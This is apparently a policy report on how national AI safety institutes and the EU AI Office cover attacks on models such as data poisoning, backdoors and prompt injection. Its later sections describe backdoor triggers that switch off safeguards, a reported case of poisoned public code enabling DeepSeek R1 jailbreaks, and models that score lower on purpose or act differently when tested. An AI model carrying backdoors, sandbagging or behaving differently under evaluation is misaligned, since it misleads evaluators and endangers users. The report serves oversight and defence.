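Some security executives doubted that early reviews would help. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security told SecureWorld (*Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, 2026) that about a third of AI incidents involve threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection. In his view, these develop after a model enters service, so a review before release catches none of them. His objection is fair for prompt injection, because an attacker can write new instructions at any time. It goes too far for data poisoning, which often happens before or during training, so a reviewer who looked for the damage could in principle find it before release.

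### The memorandum on national security

Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that covers the protection of models in more detail. According to the Congressional Research Service, he directed the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. The NSA is to act through its AI Security Center, which is separate from the US center at NIST. The work could include sharing information, testing and research with companies, and technical support.

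*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as guarding frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. This makes the NSA's AI Security Center a stronger candidate than the NIST body to handle a hostile state's attack on an American developer. But a duty to help a company protect its systems is less specific than a duty to check its finished models for backdoors.

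The memorandum has stricter rules for AI that the national security agencies use. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes a requirement for testing to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of those systems. Poisoning and sabotage chiefly threaten integrity and availability. An American model that the armed forces use should therefore get some scrutiny, even if its developer opposes voluntary testing. These instructions give no comparable assurance to a hospital or bank that buys the same model.

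### Testing behind closed doors

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not publish the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using the framework, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

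Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the records under freedom of information law and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, but nearly everything of substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group planned to continue its lawsuit.

It is also unclear which companies are taking part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Access to more models would give the agency more chances to find tampering if its testers look for it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do because the framework is secret.

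Secrecy has some justification. An attacker who knew how the government searched for backdoors could design one to escape the search. Capability tests have a similar problem, because models can learn the answers to questions that circulate widely. Fenkell gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. But the government could probably state which kinds of threat it tests for without revealing the tests.

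The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and its application to each model, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. The federation, a research group in Washington, wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors and NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would make the existing process more credible, but it would still sort models by their cyber capabilities.

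### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 administration officials directed the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's account. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the decision. The center could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

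The halt was reportedly a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. Officials had also grown more worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the halt in her statement to the newspaper, but said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving numerous agencies. Some officials thought that Trump had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

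Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, on 26 June to object. He asked them to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Budd also warned that "state actors" could disrupt American technology infrastructure by attacking AI models with prompt injection or data poisoning. He raised this while praising the NSA's expertise, and he did not ask for the center to take charge of it. Lutnick's backdoor instruction does not cover the case Budd's letter describes, in which a foreign government attacks American technology from outside.

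The halt matters more when the center discovers a backdoor in a model that anyone can download than when it discovers that a model can help a novice make a weapon. Publishing the details of the weapon finding may spread the danger. People running copies of the backdoored model need to know about the backdoor, because no single company can repair every copy, and the center could tell them which model to avoid without revealing the trigger.

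### The center's position now

Public reporting had not resumed by early November, three months after the White House declared the framework finished. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also found that the center had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

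The center has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more influence and money.

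Under the new arrangement, the White House could also change the center's priorities without a public statement like Lutnick's. It might ask the center to look for poisoned American models, or take it off security work altogether, and outsiders might not find out. The White House already influences testing beyond the center, as the autumn request to keep new models from British testers showed.

### What Congress might assign

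Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would replace this mixture of instructions and voluntary agreements with legal duties. None of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in who would do the testing:

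| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
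| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the most direct role. They would test models before a company used them internally or released them, which could put the evaluators close to the people who collect the data and run the training. The Act would also let the US center order companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight.

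The sponsors have mostly described dangers that come from the models. Jacobs's office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November. In it, she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The planned law would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from the leading developers. The government's standards for evaluators would determine whether they check for poisoned data.

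The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts applied that rule to a model that an outsider had poisoned, developers would have a financial reason to check their data, even if no evaluator asked them to.

Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, the government would rely on outside organisations to examine models, so the rules for those organisations would determine whether they looked for tampering. According to a July summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), Trahan's original bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to an under secretary and publish information about each new model's abilities, uses and risks. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the definition of an incident included poisoning, the government would at least learn of the cases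 that companies discovered.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but the secretary could use them against a poisoned model only after someone found the tampering.

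## What do the institutes of other countries cover?

The Japanese institute has published a detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning. The EU has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires the developers of some systems to guard against poisoning. The institutes in South Korea and Australia have remits broad enough to include attacks on models, but they do not mention poisoning when they describe their work. France has made its national cybersecurity agency a member of its institute.

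The table shows whether an official text for each body names attacks on models and whether the body has published work on such attacks. A general phrase such as "AI risks" does not count as naming attacks, because an institute could work on AI risks without studying attacks on models.

| Body | Legal basis | Attacks on models named | Published work on them | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
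| Japanese institute | Government decision | Yes, 12 types | Catalogue of attacks | None |
| South Korean institute | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | No, only "cyber-attacks" in general | None on poisoning; tests of data leaks in ordinary use | None of its own, but its ministry can investigate and fine |
| Australian institute | Government decision | No | None on poisoning; joint tests of AI agents | None |
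| INESIA (France) | Government decision | Only as "securing advanced models" | A threat report by its member, the cybersecurity agency | None of its own |
| Singapore institute | Government decision | Data leakage | Red-teaming for data leakage | None |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes, but mainly in rules that national authorities enforce | Code of practice with a chapter on safety and security | Can demand documents, test models, restrict them and impose fines |

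### Japan's catalogue of attacks

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its catalogue of known attacks in March 2025 and released the second edition, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), in April 2026. The institute gives two examples of the harm attacks can cause: a diagnostic system that leaks its training data violates patients' privacy, and abnormal outputs in a self-driving car can cause an accident.

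The institute assumes that developers already defend themselves against ordinary cyberattacks. Its catalogue covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. It therefore includes model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model from its answers, but not the theft of a model file by someone who breaks in through a faulty network device. The developer loses the model's secrets in both cases, so the catalogue is not a full list of the dangers to a model.

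The institute sorts the 12 types of attack by the part of the system that the attacker mainly targets:

| Target | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Training | **Data poisoning** and **model poisoning** |
| Model | **Code injection:** hiding a program in a model's file that runs when someone opens it<br>**Post-training manipulation:** altering a finished model, for example to remove its safeguards<br>**Side-channel attacks:** spying on or disturbing the hardware that runs the model |
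| Input | **Evasion:** inputs designed to cause mistakes<br>**Energy-latency attacks:** inputs designed to waste computing power<br>**Prompt injection**<br>**Knowledge poisoning:** planting false material in a database that the model consults |
| Output | **Model extraction**<br>**Information gathering:** working out what was in the training data or other private material<br>**Prompt stealing:** reconstructing someone's instructions from the result |

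According to the institute, data poisoning can do three kinds of damage. It can make the model malfunction. It can also expose other people's data. The attacker adds some records to the training set, questions the finished model many times, and infers from the answers what the other records contain. Poisoning can also prevent *unlearning*, the removal of particular training examples from what a model has learned. If a patient asked a hospital to remove her scans from a diagnostic model, poisoned data could make the removal fail.

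The institute's definition of model poisoning includes both direct changes to a model's parameters and tampering with the program that trains the model, for instance so that the model memorises its training data and later leaks it. A poisoned model may also waste computing power or give misleading explanations of its decisions.

For the second edition, the institute's staff reviewed papers from four major security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them. One of the additions is knowledge poisoning. For example, if a shop's chatbot looks up answers in a folder of company documents and someone slips in a false refund policy, the chatbot will give customers the wrong policy. A test of the model alone would not reveal the problem, because its parameters and training data are unchanged.

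The list of possible effects also grew from 11 to 15. Three of the four new effects concern availability: a model may abandon a task, refuse a legitimate request or fail to unlearn. The catalogue therefore covers some forms of model degradation as well as false or dangerous outputs.

#### Its status as guidance

The catalogue is voluntary. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Updates on “Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems”* describes it as a supplement to the institute's guide to red-teaming. Testers can use it to plan realistic attacks, and researchers can use it as a reference. Japan's communications ministry has included the first edition, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2025), in its reference material.

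The institute's staff also wrote a research paper, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), which describes the same 11 types of attack as the first edition. The paper surveys other people's findings, which is consistent with the institute's 2024 plan to do no research and development of its own.

The catalogue is strong evidence that the Japanese institute treats data poisoning as part of its subject, but no evidence that it checks models for poisoning. The entries come mostly from academic papers, which show that an attack works under certain conditions. The institute lists those conditions, some of which are demanding, such as physical access to a computer's memory. It does not estimate how often these attacks happen in practice.

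### South Korea: a legal purpose that could include poisoning

South Korea is unusual in having written its institute into law. The institute opened in November 2024, a month before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis in Article 12, titled "AI Safety Institute" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), and tasks it with researching and analysing AI safety risks.

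When the Act passed, the government described the institute in that article as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from dangers that may arise in connection with AI (Smart City Korea, 2024). This purpose covers such harm whatever its cause. If a patient received the wrong treatment from a diagnostic model, the harm would fit the description whether an attacker had poisoned the model or the developer had made a mistake. The institute could therefore study poisoning without a change in the law, but its stated purpose does not require it to.

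The Korea AI Safety Institute describes its work mainly in terms of dangers other than attacks on AI models. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight. These are the two concerns of the Bletchley Declaration, misuse and loss of control.

Two other tasks come closer to attacks on models:

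- **Research:** in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research*, the institute plans to "strengthen defenses against cyber-attacks" as AI spreads to sensitive fields. It does not specify whether it means attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI. The same research agenda includes bias, which the British government took out of the UK institute's focus.
- **National security:** in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy*, the institute undertakes to assess "AI-induced vulnerabilities in national infrastructure". A power company that relied on a poisoned model would have such a vulnerability.

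Other parts of the government have done more explicit security work. In July 2026 the science ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a guide to red-teaming AI security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the ministry had issued AI security guidelines the previous December. The institute may be leaving the security of AI systems largely to the ministry and the agency.

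#### Who can make a company cooperate?

The ministry enforces the Act. Under Article 32, companies whose models used more than a set amount of computation in training must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the ministry. Data poisoning could reasonably count as one of those risks, because it happens early in a model's life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that if the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect the company's premises and compel it to hand over data. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $21,000), which is a small amount for a large developer. The Act does not apply to AI used only for defence or national security.

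These powers do not give the institute early access to models. It had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, none before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea had no legal or institutional way for officials to receive and inspect an unreleased model. If someone had poisoned a model, people would probably already be using it by the time the institute tested it.

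### Australia: an adviser without powers

The Australian institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 and expected it to be operational from April 2026. Briefings to ministers, which the department released in partly redacted form as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), give it three functions: monitoring and evaluating advanced AI, advising agencies and regulators, and working with experts at home and abroad on how to govern the technology. It received A$29.8 million over four years.

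By February 2026, the department was telling ministers that Australia's institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The government's earlier public announcement had made it sound stronger. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. The briefing to ministers is probably the better guide, because it describes the institute's structure in detail.

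Neither the unredacted parts of the briefings nor Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* mentions attacks on models. The institute's job advertisements, as quoted on the personal blog hey.paris, list more specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stronger cyber capabilities, loss of control, "information integrity and influence risks", and broader risks from the spread of general-purpose AI. "Integrity" here probably refers to disinformation rather than tampering with a model.

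The Australian institute's remit could still cover poisoning in two ways. The department expects the institute's technical team to look for "failure modes" in advanced AI, and poisoning can cause a model to fail. The institute must also track how other agencies deal with AI risks and help ensure that they overlook none, so it should notice if no one is checking for poisoned models. It works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, so it would not have to build all the expertise itself.

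There has been a public dispute about what Australia's institute should focus on. Crikey's *Australia is Getting an AI Safety Institute* (2026) described a choice between future risks, present dangers and cooperation with institutes abroad. Poisoning is not clearly a present danger or a future risk, since an attacker may plant a backdoor now that does no harm for years.

The institute's early projects deal with how AI behaves of its own accord. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study the risks of many AI agents interacting. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on making AI systems act in line with their users' goals and values.

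### France: a cybersecurity agency inside the institute

The structure of France's institute, INESIA, could avoid a gap between AI safety and cybersecurity. It brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that specialises in digital regulation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, "securing advanced models", and supporting regulation.

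The second mission comes closer to covering attacks on models than anything the Australian institute has published. On its own, the phrase could also refer to safeguards against misuse, and the French word *sécurité* in the institute's name can mean either safety or security. ANSSI's membership makes it more plausible that the mission includes attacks on models. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* explains that AI systems have vulnerabilities of their own and that security doctrine must adapt to them.

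CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident response centre, published a 12-page review of the threats of 2025, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026). It covers both attackers' use of AI and attacks on AI systems, and includes a section on poisoning models to alter data or spread disinformation.

This work by one member does not establish that INESIA itself tests models for poisoning. The other members could leave the subject to ANSSI. INESIA's first roadmap would be the best place to check, but a record from the Assemblée nationale confirms only that it exists.

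### Singapore, Canada and India

The Singapore institute has concentrated on one kind of harm to AI systems, the leakage of confidential data. In 2026 it ran a red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to find data leaks in generative AI apps, in English and in regional languages. The apps behaved inconsistently and had inadequate protections across languages, according to a summary published with the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A chatbot that refuses to reveal a customer's address in English might reveal it in another language. Testing for leaks does not show a developer whether someone has corrupted the model.

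Canada has an institute but no general AI statute that could give it powers. The government's AI bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025 (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). The institute's best-documented commitment relevant to attacks on AI models is the Canadian government's partnership with the UK, which covers frontier risks in general.

India also has an institute, although it is not one of the ten members of the international network. In its November 2025 guidelines, the Indian government preferred to let each sector's regulator govern uses of AI, and decided that it did not need a separate AI law for now. Under that approach, the financial regulator might deal with a poisoned model in a bank and the health authorities with one in a hospital. If the bank's and the hospital's products were built on the same poisoned model, each regulator might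 see only part of the problem.

### The EU: poisoning named in law

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. It belongs to the same international network as the safety institutes, but unlike them it enforces a law, the AI Act of 2024.

Article 15 of the Act names attacks on models directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run essential infrastructure. Their developers must make them resilient against outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

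- **Data poisoning.**
- **Model poisoning**, which here means manipulating ready-trained components that go into a new model.
- **Adversarial examples**, inputs designed to make a model err, which the Japanese institute calls evasion.
- **Confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.**

Under Article 15, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to consider whether someone could have slipped false examples into the training data, and whether the free model it built on came from a trustworthy source. Good test results alone would not be a sufficient defense. The words "where appropriate" make it debatable how much checking is enough.

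Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that the largest models exceed. Their developers have four duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, which the Act calls *adversarial testing*.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
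4. Adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not mention data poisoning. The duty to protect the model clearly covers a thief who breaks into a data centre, but it fits poisoning through public web pages less well. A regulator could still treat large-scale poisoning as a systemic risk under the second duty.

#### Which duties apply now?

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can require documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for changes, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

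Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Park reports that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so companies may not have to comply until December 2027.

Different bodies also enforce the two articles. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities are therefore mainly responsible for enforcing the EU's clearest rule on poisoning, and the AI Office has to rely on the more general wording of Article 55. The AI Office still has much stronger means of obtaining evidence than the UK institute or the US center, which depend on companies' consent.

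### What the international network tests together

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also run joint tests. Australia's AI Safety Institute says it has contributed to exercises that aimed to improve how countries test general-purpose models, check how AI works in different languages, and assess risks from AI agents, such as data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. It lists neither data poisoning nor model poisoning.

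Prompt injection can cause data leaks, but agents can also leak data when nobody attacks them. The network's joint exercise on agents showed that they had trouble handling sensitive data even in harmless tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed with a joint evaluation of leaks in "routine, non-adversarial use". They suggest that an agent may not understand how sensitive a piece of information is or who will read its answer, or may make things up. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a staff meeting for a client might include an employee's medical leave.

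Institutes can run such tests jointly with comparative ease, since they can give the same tasks to the same agent and compare the results. A joint test for poisoning would need a different design, because the institutes do not know in advance whether a commercial model contains a backdoor. One institute could plant a backdoor in a freely available model and ask the others to find it. This would measure how well they detect tampering without requiring any developer to reveal its data.

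## How do mandates separate misuse of a model from manipulation of a model?

Most mandates list dangers without distinguishing misuse of a model from manipulation of it. An institute could distinguish them by who acts, what that person intends, or who or what is harmed. The choice of criterion changes how several common cases are classified.

A model with a backdoor can pass every test for misuse, so evaluators can rely on a reassuring result only if nobody has tampered with the model. Separate teams can still handle misuse and manipulation if one of them checks for tampering.

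### Two meanings of "manipulation"

Official texts use "manipulation" for both tampering with a model and a model's influence over people. The intended meaning is usually clear from what is being manipulated. Training data, weights or components indicate tampering, and users or voters indicate influence.

- **The UK institute** uses both senses. The AI Security Institute has a Human Influence team that studies whether AI can manipulate people. In one of its experiments, a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, to work out that player's gender, and a chatbot can take either role. In the institute's plans for safeguards, however, "manipulation of model weights" means model poisoning.
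- **The Japanese institute** means tampering. The Japan AI Safety Institute uses "post-training model manipulation" for changes to a finished model.
- **The EU's AI Act** contains both. Article 5 bans some AI systems that use manipulative techniques on people, while Article 15 deals with attackers who manipulate training data.
- **The International AI Safety Report**, a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations support, keeps the two apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "manipulation" for influence over people and "tampering" for interference with a model's development.

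The U.S. Department of Commerce combined the two subjects when it told the US center to look for both "malign foreign influence" and backdoors in adversaries' systems. The two can be the same problem. If a government made a company train its chatbot to defend that government's foreign policy, it would be manipulating the model in order to sway the model's users.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers such political bias the least worrying form of hidden influence over a model. The bias appears all the time, so testers can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. But people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and government assessments of bias can easily become political. The UK institute would have particular difficulty with this kind of tampering, because Peter Kyle said it would not focus on bias.

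### Three ways to draw the line

One way to separate misuse from manipulation is by who acts. By this test, misuse is by the model's own user, and manipulation is by an outsider, the developer, or one of the developer's employees. If nobody acts, the problem is an accident. Vassilev and colleagues separate two kinds of prompting attack this way. The user carries out a direct attack, while a third party carries out an indirect one, often with the user as the victim.

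The criterion works less well when an attacker signs up as a user. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a chatbot into giving biased answers and then rate those answers "thumbs up". If the developer uses those ratings in training, the attackers can gradually change the chatbot's behaviour for everyone without breaking into any system.

Misuse usually harms the public, such as the victims of a fraud. Manipulation first impairs the model, then harms the people who rely on it, and that harm can spread to others. If someone rigs a coding assistant to write insecure software, for example, the programmer who uses it is harmed first, and then everyone whose data the software holds.

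A person's intent can help separate misuse from manipulation. Someone who misuses a model normally wants it to work well, because they need its help, while a saboteur wants it to work badly. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to work well until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne draw a similar distinction between *model sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, and *model subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. They expect sabotage to be easier to detect, because ordinary performance tests measure the lost capability.

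Intent is often the hardest of the three to establish. Testers can observe a model's behaviour, but they may not know who caused it or why.

### How two reference works sort the risks

Institute staff worked on both the International AI Safety Report and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, though neither is a mandate. The UK institute helps run the Report's secretariat.

#### Categories based on how harm happens

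Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories:

- **Misuse**, also called malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause harm.
- **Malfunctions:** AI fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways.
- **Systemic risks:** harm results from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses or weaker critical thinking. The EU uses the same term differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

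Bengio and colleagues do not give attacks on models their own category, and discuss them mainly in two short boxes. One box, in the section on cyberattacks under malicious use, covers prompt injection, data poisoning and tampering. The other, in the section on reliability under malfunctions, explains how prompt injection can make an agent act against its user's wishes.

Prompt injection is therefore malicious use from the attacker's side and a malfunction from the user's side. The classification allows for this, since Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories can overlap and do not cover everything. But if an institute gave each category to a different team, both teams might study prompt injection, or each might leave it to the other.

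#### Categories based on the attacker's aim

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) adds misuse enablement to attackers' three classic aims of compromising availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system. Privacy here includes the secrecy of a model's weights.

The fourth aim brings part of misuse into the same taxonomy as data poisoning. Under that taxonomy, a criminal who defeats a chatbot's safeguards and an outsider who corrupts its training data are both attackers.

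It does not include all misuse, however. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, then send it to thousands of strangers who owe nothing. This misuses the model without getting around any restriction, because the request looked innocent. Vassilev and colleagues also do not specify what kind of harm the attacker intends. An institute that studies misuse must also find out how much the model's answers would help a criminal.

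One attack can serve several aims. For example, manipulating a model's training data can make the model easier to misuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned data that gives a model a trigger word, which removes the model's restrictions for anyone who types the word. Banerjee and Aarne cite a case from 2025 with a similar result. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

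The Japan AI Safety Institute lists "safeguard bypass" alongside malfunctions as a harm to a system's integrity, and does not give misuse a separate aim. Getting a forbidden answer from a model therefore counts as damage to the system's integrity under the Japanese catalogue, but as enabling misuse under the American one.

### Six cases

The table applies the criteria and both sets of categories to six cases. The intent entries give the likely aim, which investigators might never confirm.

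| Case | Who acts | Who or what suffers first | Likely intent | Category in Bengio and colleagues | Aim in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past safeguards to seek help with a crime | User | The public | Commit the crime | Misuse | Misuse enablement |
| Prompt injection by a stranger | Outsider | The user | Redirect the model | Misuse and malfunctions | Integrity, availability or privacy |
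| Poisoned training documents | Outsider or insider | The model's working | Change or weaken the model | Misuse | Any of the four |
| A foreign model shipped with a backdoor | Developer | The customer | Control the model after its sale | Misuse | Mainly integrity |
| Stolen model weights | Outsider or insider | The developer | Copy, misuse or study the model | Closest to misuse | Privacy |
| An accidental fault | Nobody | The user | None | Malfunctions | Outside the taxonomy |

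A user who seeks a model's help with a crime is the clearest example of misuse. The user needs a capable model to carry it out, and the public is harmed. The only complication is that a safeguard has failed, so part of the model has also failed to work as intended.

**Prompt injection** is harder to classify because the attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the model may work as well as before once the hidden instruction is gone. It is not manipulation if that means altering the model, but judged by who acts, it is clearly an attack by an outsider. The AI Security Institute takes the second view and calls it a third-party attack. It chose such attacks on agents as the subject of its first challenge inviting the public to look for weaknesses.

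The victim can also be someone other than the user. If a stranger's email made an AI office assistant send false invoices to customers, the customers who paid them would lose money, as they would in an ordinary fraud.

Poisoned training documents show why intent matters. Someone might publish false claims about a medicine to mislead readers, without thinking about AI. If a developer then trained a model on the page, the model might repeat the claims just as it would after a deliberate attack on the model. An institute that studied only attackers would probably treat this as a data quality problem, although patients would face the same danger.

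When a foreign developer ships a model with a backdoor, the model does what its developer wanted, unlike in the usual case of an outsider attacking somebody else's model. Banerjee and Aarne can still call this a failure of integrity, because they define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and the developer kept the backdoor secret from the customer despite having authorised it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise treat supplying a maliciously designed model as model poisoning. The US center's mandate explicitly mentions backdoors in foreign models, at least those from adversaries.

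Stealing a model's weights is not manipulation, because the original model keeps working normally. Theft matches the privacy aim in NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.), but the taxonomy describes attackers who control the training data, the model or the material it reads, or who can send it questions. Breaking into the developer's computers to copy a file is closer to ordinary hacking, and the Japanese institute excludes such break-ins from its catalogue for much the same reason. The theft may still lead to misuse if the thief removes the copy's safeguards, or to manipulation if the thief uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original.

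An accidental fault may at first be impossible to tell from an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A traveller who relied on that answer would be in the same position if an attacker had planted the false policy, but only the attack would fall within NIST's taxonomy.

#### Which criterion suits a mandate?

The criteria give the most consistent answers on the first case and the least consistent on prompt injection and foreign backdoors. The institutes do not follow any one criterion consistently. The US center's backdoor task depends on a model's country of origin, and the Japanese catalogue depends on the method of attack. The UK agenda separates people who misuse a model from people who disrupt it, but assigns both to the team that works on safeguards.

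A mandate based on who acted, or why, is hard to apply because investigators often learn these things last. If staff could examine a faulty model only after someone had shown that an attacker was responsible, they might never start. A mandate based on harm would let them start earlier, but it would also cover ordinary faults, so an institute with limited staff would need another way to choose its cases. The attacker's identity and intent, once known, could determine which agency took over.

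### Do misuse tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model?

Critics can argue that the distinction between misuse and manipulation fails even if a mandate defines it well, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

Suppose somebody has poisoned a model so that a secret phrase switches off its safeguards. Testers send it 1,000 dangerous requests, none of which contains the phrase, and it refuses them all. If they report that its safeguards are strong, they describe its ordinary behaviour correctly but underestimate how much it would help a criminal who knows the phrase.

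If a clean model and a backdoored one are equally likely to pass a test, the result does not help tell them apart. Testers who put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the test should still put it at 1% afterwards. Their conclusion that the model is hard to misuse therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with it, which they did not test.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Even a trigger of just four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^4 possible combinations, or ten quadrillion. An attacker can also require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes insecure code only when its input contains both the name of a particular company and signs of American software. The developer's own tests would probably never include both.

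According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoning, nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor effectively from a deployed model, even if testers find it.

#### How far does the argument reach?

The argument applies mainly to reassuring results. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a serious crime, the finding is valid whether or not the model has a backdoor. A finding that the model cannot do something is less reliable, because an attacker might have trained it to hide an ability or sabotaged it so that it performs badly.

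Testers already have a similar problem with models that nobody has attacked. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Misuse testing relies on a model behaving the same way outside the test, and tampering is only one reason it might not.

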